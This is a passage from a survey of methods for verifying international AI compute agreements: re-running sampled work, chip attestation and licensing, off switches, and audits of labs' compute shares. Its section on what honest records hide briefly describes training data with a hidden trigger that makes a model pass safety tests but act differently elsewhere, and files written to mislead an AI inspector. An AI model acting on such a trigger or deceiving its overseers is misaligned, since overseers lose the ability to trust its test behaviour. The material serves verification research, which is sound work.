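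Many of the methods discussed at the workshop were not ready for large-scale use, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert in the field, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy as of 1 December. David points out that a treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working taps and sensors would let those data centers restart for permitted work, which would make a pause much less expensive.

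## Re-running samples of declared work

Sensors and taps record traces of what the chips in a data center did, and the operator declares what work produced them. A verifier can test the declaration by re-running part of the work and comparing the results. Yonadav Shavit proposed this for AI agreements in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit built on proof of learning, an earlier technique that lets developers show that they trained a model they say is theirs.

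In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The operator keeps a history of every training run, detailed enough to show how the run arrived at those weights. Inspectors later collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, ask the operator which declared run produced each one, and re-run parts of that training to check the answer. A snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of undeclared training.

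The verifier needs the snapshots because re-running alone shows only that a training history is consistent. An operator could submit an accurate history of a run it did elsewhere and use these chips for something else. But a verifier who distrusts the chips' maker will also distrust snapshots that the chips take of themselves. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use network taps to record the chips' traffic, and the operator has to show that its declared work matches that record.

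### From commitment to comparison

A check of a training run has four steps:

1. **Commitment.** During the run, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals. It also keeps the data, the code and the starting values of any random numbers. It sends the verifier a hash of each file, so it cannot change a file later without the verifier noticing.
2. **Random choice.** The verifier picks some pairs of neighboring saves. The operator could not have known which ones, so it had to keep an honest record of all of them.
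3. **Re-execution.** The operator loads the earlier save of each pair into a trusted cluster, together with the code and the data for that segment. The cluster checks the hashes and repeats the training.
4. **Comparison.** The cluster compares the resulting weights with the later save and reports only whether they match.

For inference, the verifier picks prompts instead of training checkpoints and re-runs them to check the model's answers. The operator therefore has to store its customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing them, but customers may object, and some AI companies offer not to keep prompts. To address these concerns, the operator could delete the data after a few days, or keep only a sample that the verifier selects from the hashes.

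### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier makes n independent checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As with network traffic, the number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculated that re-running 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computing behind OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. About 30 ordinary server processors could do it in a day, even while imitating an AI chip in software.

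Sampling takes more compute for training because each segment is so large. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. If the operator saves the weights every hour, the run has about 700 segments, and 300 checks would repeat 43% of it. Saving every four minutes cuts this to about 3%, but a trusted cluster of 100 H100s would still need almost three months to run the checks. At that rate, the saved weights alone would fill about 1.5 petabytes for a model with 72 billion weights.

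A verifier who looks only for larger falsehoods needs fewer checks. If 10% of the segments were false, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment, and the 100 chips could finish those checks in just over eight days.

Some forgeries contain very few false segments. For example, an operator might join the records of two runs, so that only the segment where they meet is false. If that is one segment in 10,000, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier also apply a test that takes little compute to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

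### What would rule out a forged record

Baker and colleagues require a declaration to be *faithful*, meaning that the declared work produces the declared result, and *unique*, meaning that nobody could in practice produce such a record without doing the work. Re-running the work tests only faithfulness. Shavit left forgery as an open problem in 2023, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as one two years later.

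The known defenses limit what a forger can choose. The verifier can require the model's starting weights and the order of its training data to be verifiably random, which defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged data order. It can also test whether each saved model shows signs of having memorized the data it was trained on most recently, as real models do. Baker and colleagues consider these defenses powerful, but researchers have tested them in only a few experiments. A random order is also incompatible with reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, now a major part of how developers train their best models.

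The declared code is another weak point, because it might reproduce the right weights without doing any real training. Baker and colleagues propose that operators submit training code in standard parts, including separate parts for measuring the model's error, calculating gradients and updating the weights. The verifier could then swap in its own gradient calculation and check whether the results stay the same. This leaves fewer places to hide a trick, but the part that measures the error can still contain almost anything, so inspectors would have to concentrate on it.

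### A cluster that both sides can trust

To re-run a job, the trusted cluster needs the operator's code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart call the need for access to the code a major downside, and expect that in some futures this information would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The operator has to be sure that the cluster will not leak anything, and the verifier has to be sure that it will not approve false records.

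Building a chip that both sides trust is probably not feasible. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's June 2026 draft system overview instead proposes separate machines for each side. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, sit inside the operator's data center with no connection to an outside network. All the clusters receive the same data and perform the same check. A result can leave only if their results match, and the operator sees everything that leaves.

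Each side still needs fast AI chips for its own cluster, and such chips are too complex to secure fully. The draft pairs them with a much simpler device that the side built itself. This device sends the inputs to the fast chips and compares their output with the declared answer. It withholds that answer from the chips so that compromised chips cannot fake a match.

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement. A system called CIVET analyzed warhead radiation measurements on simple hardware that both sides could examine, and showed inspectors only a yes-or-no result. CIVET had a single fixed task, but a trusted cluster for AI has to run whatever code the operator declares.

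Some information would still leak, because a machine rigged to fail checks can pass one bit to the verifier with each failure. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Cankaya also leaves open how to bring power and instructions into the room securely.

### Why honest runs give different numbers

Two computers can run the same calculation correctly and get slightly different results. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

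An AI chip splits each sum among many circuits. The order in which it combines the parts depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how this order affects the output of models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size on a graphics processor shifted these numbers by about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit, and by up to 0.03 with one form of compression. The effect can be much larger inside a language model, where Cankaya found that a major software update changed the internal values by 1% to 5%.

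A verifier who accepts approximate matches has to decide how much difference to allow. Honest operators will fail if the tolerance is too small, but one that is too large could let an operator run modified software, fit in some undeclared work or hide messages in the differences. Statistical methods published in 2025 limit how much information an operator could smuggle out in those differences, but they cannot reduce it to zero.

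Cankaya's experiments show that checking inference by re-running it mostly does not require a tolerance for small differences. On Nvidia chips with standard software, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software, the model's format, the division of work among chips and the batch size stayed the same. Results also matched between two chips of the same type. The only randomness came from certain programs for compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Of everything the operator would have to record, only the batch size changes while the model is running, and it is a single number per step. This does not slow the chips down.

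The verifier can re-run the work on a different kind of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In the most complex part of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet handle "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, and Cankaya expects that the program could handle them.

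Other developers have written software whose results do not depend on the batch size. According to Cankaya, a 2025 version from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab processed about 20% less text per second, while DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for its V4 model in April 2026. However, such software removes one way for a verifier to detect undeclared requests. With standard software, an undeclared extra request in a batch can change the rounding of the declared ones, and re-running those would reveal the mismatch.

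Reproducing training is less advanced than reproducing inference. Cankaya tested only inference, and some common training programs add numbers in an unpredictable order, so their results can vary slightly between runs. Predictable replacements exist, and DeepSeek uses them. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini model on what it called fully deterministic infrastructure. A developer can therefore make its own training repeatable, but letting a distrustful outsider repeat it on other machines is harder. It may be enough for the repeated training to match within a tolerance, since in some experiments the random differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating.

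Even with exact matching, a mismatch could come from a false declaration, a wrong version number in the records or a rare hardware error. A cheater who can always blame a malfunction has much less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

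### Making the chip-hours add up

Re-running can confirm the jobs an operator declares, but it cannot show whether the operator left any out. To check for undeclared jobs, the verifier adds up the computation used by the confirmed jobs and compares the total with what the site's chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove that it has not trained a model above the limit.

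The difficulty is in converting FLOP into chip-hours. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s supply 21.6 million chip-hours, and power readings can confirm that the chips were active. Suppose the operator declares 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work and re-running confirms it. The number of chip-hours this explains is

declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

At 40% utilization, the declared work would take 20.8 million hours, or 96% of the total. But if the operator's engineers achieved 50%, it took only 16.7 million hours. That would leave 4.9 million hours, enough for almost 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, which is close to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

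A cautious verifier would therefore assume 50%. An honest operator that managed only 40% would then be unable to account for 23% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and how well engineers have adapted it to the chips. They suggest estimating the best utilization achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the operator reach it. A verifier might not want to give a rival this help, since it would make the rival's chips more productive.

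Operators could also exaggerate how much computing their declared work needed, for example by declaring the same job twice or submitting code full of unnecessary calculations. Duplicates are fairly easy to look for, but Baker and colleagues think padded code would be harder to counter.

Accounting is easier when the record keeper has no reason to lie. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how many FLOP each customer used and report the totals to the US government twice a year. A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information.

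*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests accounting for more than 95% of developers' compute, leaving at most 5% for generating material for secret reinforcement learning. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5% would still supply 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilization, more than the limit in the example.

A verifier could also check memory, because a chip cannot run a model without holding its weights. Cankaya's overview describes a method in which the verifier fills all spare memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it on a tight deadline. An operator that had replaced the data could not answer in time. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's, so a hidden copy of the data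 nearby might go unnoticed.

### Proofs that need no trusted cluster

Cryptography may eventually replace the trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets others check that a calculation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. The operator would compute the proof, and the verifier would check it without handling the operator's weights or data.

These proofs still take far more computation than the work they verify. The largest language models in Cankaya's survey of the field have 13 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds on a single A100, the H100's predecessor, to prove one pass through a model of that size with 2,048 tokens. The pass itself should take the chip just under half a second at 40% utilization, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long.

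Sampling makes even these proofs practical for inference, but not for training. At zkLLM's speed, about 90 A100s could prove 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each in a day. If proofs of training had the same overhead, proving 3% of the segments of a run would take about 60 times as much computing as the run itself. Cankaya cites a survey which found that specialized hardware could make proofs 10 to 100 times faster, but zkLLM already runs on a graphics processor, so it probably has part of that gain.

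Rounding also complicates the proofs. They work with whole numbers, so they would have to include every rounding step to match a chip's output exactly, which Cankaya describes as an open and intricate problem. Most existing systems also reveal the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), which developers often keep secret. Re-running looks like the better choice for now, and Cankaya keeps the proofs as a backup for when they mature.

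### What honest records can still hide

Even a perfect match between the declared and repeated work does not show what the work is for. An operator can report its code and data truthfully and still be training a model for something the agreement forbids. The data might teach the model a dangerous skill in a form that inspectors do not recognize, or include a hidden trigger that makes the model behave well in safety tests and differently elsewhere. For inference, Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The computation matches what the operator declared, and only the content of the requests violates the agreement.

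Someone therefore has to examine the content of the data, but there is far too much for people to read. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the data has the statistical patterns of ordinary text or code, tracing samples back to a public source, and using an AI model to search for anything suspicious. Data generated by other AI models is harder to trace, because the verifier would also have to check the program that produced it.

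AI inspectors are at an early stage. Hausenloy and Li built one from Anthropic's Claude, but it read measurements such as power and memory use to distinguish training from inference, which is much easier than judging what a model is for. The operator's files can also contain text written to mislead an inspector that reads them.

The verifier's one lasting advantage is that the operator cannot change records it has committed to. If the operator must also keep those records for years, inspectors can return with better tools, and an operator that deceives inspectors today cannot be sure of deceiving later ones. But this requirement conflicts with the simplest way to protect customers' privacy, which is to delete the data within days.

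## Security features built into chips

Re-running a job requires a trusted cluster, and verifiers using taps and sensors can only infer from outside what a chip is doing. A chip that kept an accurate record of its work would make much of this equipment unnecessary. Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could reveal more about a workload than any other method, because they work directly with its code and data. They also find these features especially hard to trust, since the operator possesses the chip and a rival's company may have designed it.

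### Secure boot, confidential computing and attestation

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. With *secure boot*, the chip checks at startup that the firmware has a valid digital signature, normally the manufacturer's, and won't run if it doesn't. Rollback protection adds a counter that can only go up, so the chip also rejects old versions with known flaws. If secure boot works and the approved firmware logs every job, the operator cannot simply install firmware that doesn't.

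*Confidential computing* is meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering data while a processor is using it. Two parties who distrust each other can then combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. For example, a developer and a verifier first read the program that will test a model. The developer then supplies the model's weights, the verifier supplies the test questions, and the hardware runs the program and releases only the score. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

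*Attestation* gives outsiders evidence that these protections are active. As the chip starts, it measures the software it loads and signs a report of the measurements with a secret key. Nvidia describes such a report for the H100. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of approved software. The report shows that a genuine chip started in a known state, but not what it computed afterwards.

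### From a signed start to a signed record of work

Baker and colleagues outline how approved system software could extend attestation to the work itself:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where the weights and data will be in memory.
2. The software checks this declaration against the code and the data moving through the chip. It cannot assume that the cluster's output is the model, because an operator could disguise the weights as something else.
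3. The software checks whether the job meets the agreement's rules, such as a required safety test.
4. The chip signs a certificate with the result, which the operator gives to the verifier.

An operator might withhold an inconvenient certificate, so each chip could also count its certificates in memory that the operator cannot edit. If a chip has produced 412 certificates and the verifier has received only 411, the verifier would know that one is missing.

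Adding up FLOP across many chips is difficult because the same work can be counted more than once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a scheme in which every intermediate result carries a receipt for the computing that went into it. Suppose one chip does 5 units of work and sends the result to two others, which each do 1 more unit before combining their results. Their receipts add up to 6 + 6 = 12 units, but the three chips did only 7. The receipts therefore have to record where each unit came from as well as the total.

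Simple versions of signed training records already exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on them by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. To use these records, an auditor needs detailed logs of the code and data, and a developer can still run other jobs without the recording software.

### What current chips were built to protect

Chipmakers added these features mainly for customers who rent computing and don't want the cloud company to see their data. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA advertises them for protecting models on its Hopper (including the H100), Blackwell and Rubin chips. Huawei and Google have also built or announced versions.

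Until recently, Nvidia's version of confidential computing could not cover a job spread over many chips, a major limitation that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still noted in April 2026. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and VentureBeat called it the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. Nvidia lists the system's chips as in full production. A training run on 10,000 chips would fill about 139 of these racks, so a verifier would still have to combine the racks' reports.

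Physical access is a more lasting problem. Confidential computing protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the machines, but such features are generally not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Under an AI agreement, the operator is the party under suspicion, and it can keep the chips in its own building for years.

These features have a mixed record against other attacks. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Some products have improved. For example, publicly known methods of bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones that have missed several years of updates. But a manufacturer usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a chip it has already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

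*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the protections on chips don't have to be perfect. A state's laboratory could probably defeat them on one chip, but repeating this on thousands would be impractical. Inspectors could also look for signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors check their seals. This reasoning applies only to attacks that must be repeated on each chip, not to a software flaw common to every chip or a change made before the chips left the factory.

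### Chips that stop without a permit

Attestation can reveal a violation but cannot stop it. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid license from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a minimal design that could run on existing chips. Each license is a small signed file containing a chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, a processor's basic time steps.

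The chip checks that the identity is its own, that the number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It records the number so that the license cannot work twice, and then counts down the cycles as it computes. When none are left, it stops until it receives another license. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, these last

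10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds

or just under a week.

The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a command to stop. The design therefore relies on permission that expires, since the owner would gain nothing by blocking a license. The chip does not need an internet connection, because staff can deliver the license file by any route.

Licensing would be most useful for chips that inspectors cannot find. A state could claim to have lost a shipment that it had sent to a secret site. If those chips needed licenses to run and nobody issued any, they would soon stop working wherever they were. This would make gaps in a chip registry less dangerous, but only if the missing chips had the mechanism.

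Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first version in three months and a more robust one in six, and that deployment could take less than a year. The firmware version needs no new hardware, so it would mainly require engineering time and work to administer the licenses. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary features, but they don't specify how much protected memory is free for recording used licenses. If a chip had room to record only 100 licenses over five years, each would have to last about 18 days, and a regulator that stopped issuing them might have to wait that long for the chip to stop.

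Chips already sold would get the mechanism only if their owners installed the new firmware. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty, but this would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips. The firmware version is also vulnerable to physical tampering, and a more resistant hardware version would take two to four years.

### A second processor that applies agreed rules

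This form of offline licensing switches a chip on or off without examining its work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and seal both, along with the chip's memory, inside a secure enclosure. The added processor could read the data going in and out, sign certificates about the work and, if the parties want, block work that breaks a rule. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by burning out microscopic fuses.

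The parties could update the rules as AI changes. They might limit the FLOP in a training run, require safety tests at regular intervals, or let a trained model leave the chips only in encrypted form that other approved chips can read. The last rule would make a model's weights harder to steal.

Petrie and Aarne expect a working version to cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. Even $100 million would buy only about 3,300 H100s at $30,000 each. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into one system. They suggest starting with the network card that connects a server to others, because it sits on an important data path and data centers can replace it. They want the finished system to add ideally 1% to 2% to the cost of a data center, though they think 20% might be acceptable with strong political support.

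If the system fits easily into existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers have to build it in, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to new designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being important for frontier AI, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An agreement that slowed chip production would lengthen that total.

The enclosure may be the hardest part. For verification alone, it only has to reveal tampering, but for enforcement it must disable the chip before an attacker gets control. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors with the highest US certification for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, and AI chips produce far more heat than these processors.

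### Twenty mechanisms rated

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms appear more than once below because different versions of them have different ratings.

| Rating | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Currently deployable:** working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records; recognizing workloads in cooperative data centers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection | Refusing cloud customers; export controls; training licenses based on developers' reports |
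| **Near-term:** needs engineering but no basic research | Recognizing disguised workloads; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registry; attestation using existing commercial features | Outside limits on cluster size; controls on the chipmaking supply chain |
| **Requires R&D:** plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters in chips; attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexible guarantees; attestation that withstands a state | Off switches in chips; remote disablement; training licenses enforced by hardware |
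| **Speculative:** no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, for political reasons |

The paper concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. Of the six it lists as the core of a treaty's verification system, four require R&D: FLOP counters, proof of training, flexible guarantees and off switches. Physical inspection is available now, and supply chain controls are already partly in use. The conclusion therefore holds for automated checks, but a treaty that relied more on inspectors could start sooner if governments accepted the intrusion.

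The ratings are one author's judgment of published research, and secret work may be further along. The ratings look much more pessimistic than Petrie's estimate of less than a year for offline licensing, but most of the difference comes from the choice of opponent. Petrie wanted to make smuggled chips expensive and unreliable to use, while the treaty ratings are based on what would work against a state with its own laboratories.

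The paper's timeline gives 18 months to four years for developing such mechanisms and another four years for deploying them widely. Work that began in April 2026 would then finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can require new chip features largely because so few companies make the chips, and the paper's guess is that this leverage could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. If it weakens by about 2032, most of the possible completion dates would be too late.

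### Chips designed by a rival

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets an outsider control a chip or read its data. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, but Chinese officials could not easily check this because Nvidia's designs are secret.

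Under an AI agreement, China would have the same reason to doubt reports from Nvidia chips in American data centers as the United States would have to doubt reports from Huawei chips in China. For Nvidia chips in China, the United States might trust Nvidia but not the operator, who could tamper with the chips. China would worry that Nvidia could alter them through a firmware update, since the manufacturer normally holds the key that approves new firmware.

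One option is to publish the design of the security parts so that experts from both sides could search it for hidden functions. Engineers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are existing open-source designs. A guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip and doesn't have to be as fast, so publishing its design would reveal few trade secrets.

They would also have to confirm that the factory built what the designers published. Inspectors could choose finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer and compare microscope images with the design. This destroys the chips, but the cost is tolerable. If a factory had altered 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million.

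A backdoor in the original design would be in every chip, so inspectors would not need a large sample, but they would have to recognize it in a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Checking only a small, open security component is much easier, though Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors must also confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. The manufacturer would also have to give up its usual sole authority to approve firmware.

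Petrie and Aarne suggest another safeguard: using guarantee processors from three manufacturers and accepting the majority result. A single compromised processor could then not falsify a result, although it might still be able to sabotage the chip. Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable over a longer period.

### The off switch as a weapon

A state that can disable its rival's AI chips could use that power in a trade dispute or a war, and the damage would grow as the rival's economy came to depend on AI. Licensing makes this especially easy because the state only has to stop renewing licenses. Nvidia argued during the 2025 dispute that kill switches would also help hackers. The usual reply to the concern about political misuse is that any shutdown could require approval from several parties.

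How much this helps depends on the number of signatures a license needs. Suppose that five states can sign:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to disable a chip | What a state needs to keep its own chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Only its own signature |
| 3 | 3 | Two other states |
| 5 | 1 | All the other states |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that one signature could be enough, so that a chip stops only if every signatory refuses to sign. This protects well against abuse, but a signatory that breaks the agreement can keep licensing its own chips. If the United States and China are the only signatories, either each can license its own chips or each can shut down the other's. A compromise would require signatures from other states or an international body that both sides accepted.

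Changing the rules raises a similar problem. In the same proposal, all the approving states must sign new rules, which expire after perhaps three months. If nobody could extend the old rules, one state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new rules. If one state could extend the old rules alone, it might secretly keep using them after the others had adopted tighter ones. Requiring a majority to extend the old rules avoids both problems, but with three approving states, two could join forces against the third.

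Designers could also guarantee that small clusters and certain approved models will always run, so that a shutdown would do less harm to ordinary users. But nobody could reliably fix a loophole in that guarantee later, and a state limited to the guaranteed uses could not do frontier research.

The simplest way to keep the off switch from being used as a weapon is to leave it out and have chips only report on their work. Baker and colleagues also describe a compromise in which an operator's own side issues the licenses and the verifier can see them but not veto them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that agreements relying on verification alone would be more stable in most cases than those enforced by chips, because if one side is caught cheating, the other can resume its own work immediately. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has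 secretly learned to bypass the controls gains a head start while its rival's chips are still locked. Enforcement would be better if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond, but the paper described this as not particularly plausible in 2025.

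## Auditing how AI companies divide their compute

Sealed enclosures and off switches suit rivals that expect each other to cheat, and most of them are years away. AI companies under one government could start a joint slowdown sooner if each published what share of its compute goes to improving its AI, to safety work and to customers, and outsiders checked the figures. The companies would keep their chips running but use fewer of them to develop the next model.

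The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, calls such reports verified compute allocation disclosures. In November 2026, two of its researchers, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, published a method for producing them.

### From a log to a published share

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, divide the work into four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and who started it. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data, and a link to any AI agent that launched the job. For customers' requests, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the data later goes into training.
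2. The company converts the hours of its different chips into H100-equivalents and adds them up. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its likely error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
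4. An independent auditor checks the report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company before and during a slowdown:

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data going back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
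| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together show the compute used to improve the company's AI. That share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the difference goes to customers.

The starting point is roughly realistic for Anthropic. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing's (2026) report on its filing to go public, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so the same cap would have taken less from its research.

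In an AI Futures Project blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster and should be used to set up a more durable agreement. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

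Even honest companies could calculate their shares differently. Suppose 100,000 new chips do research while 200,000 H100s serve customers. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the compute, and if it counts as three, research takes 60%. Companies could also differ on whether to count the chips that cloud providers such as Amazon use to serve a developer's models, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes as debatable. A company that uses 660,000 of its million chips for capabilities research has a share of 66%. If it also counts 200,000 chips at its cloud partners, the share falls to 55%, with no change in its research. Since a developer may be unable to move those chips to research, a cautious auditor would leave them out.

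### Why the basic audit is too weak

Dean and Larsen themselves argue that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A cap on research would give a company much more reason to mislabel jobs, because each research job it logged as something else would make room for another. Their diagram of the method marks seven points of attack, five of them in the logging.

Two of the failures that most worry Dean and Larsen could happen without deliberate deception. A company could benefit from research done on compute outside its log, or it could put capabilities research in the wrong category. Staff who know that one category counts against a cap will tend to find reasons to use another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

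Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. An auditor who examined only these companies' own records would therefore miss most of the places where somebody could do research for them.

Compute reported as idle also needs checking. In the example, it is 7% of the total, or 70,000 chips for a company with a million chips. Power meters could show whether those chips were off, and technical checks on individual jobs could test other entries in the log.

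Dean and Larsen also propose making lying riskier. Companies would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and would later submit them in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties. Anthropic's stock market filing already gives a rough division of its compute costs, though in dollars rather than chip-hours. A chief executive who faces legal liability for a false figure has a reason to check what the staff report. Liability would not stop executives willing to take the risk, and it would be less effective against employees who deceive the executives.

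### Where capabilities research ends

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They need a broad definition because safety and capabilities research overlap so much. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A test that exposes a model's mistakes shows its developer what to fix. Asking researchers about their intentions wouldn't settle such cases, because the company can use the result for either purpose.

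Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the compute it covers must substantially slow AI progress, this must hold even if companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies compute for safety work and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of what AI can do.

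The proposed definition of capabilities research is meant to include some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up AI, and it largely leaves out activities that need little compute. If it proves too hard to apply, a suggested fallback is to drop the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

This caution would make safety research that also improves capabilities compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20%, and a company under commercial pressure might cut the safety research first. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute. Auditors would then not need to separate safety research from capabilities research, but the cap would apply to all safety research.

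The 30 published project descriptions would be a useful check on large-scale mislabeling. If 10% of the compute in the exempt category went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, by the same calculation as for re-run training segments. But someone would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research from a description provided by the company.

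### What a 6% error allows

With stronger measures, Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% of its compute is 60,000 chips. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could perform

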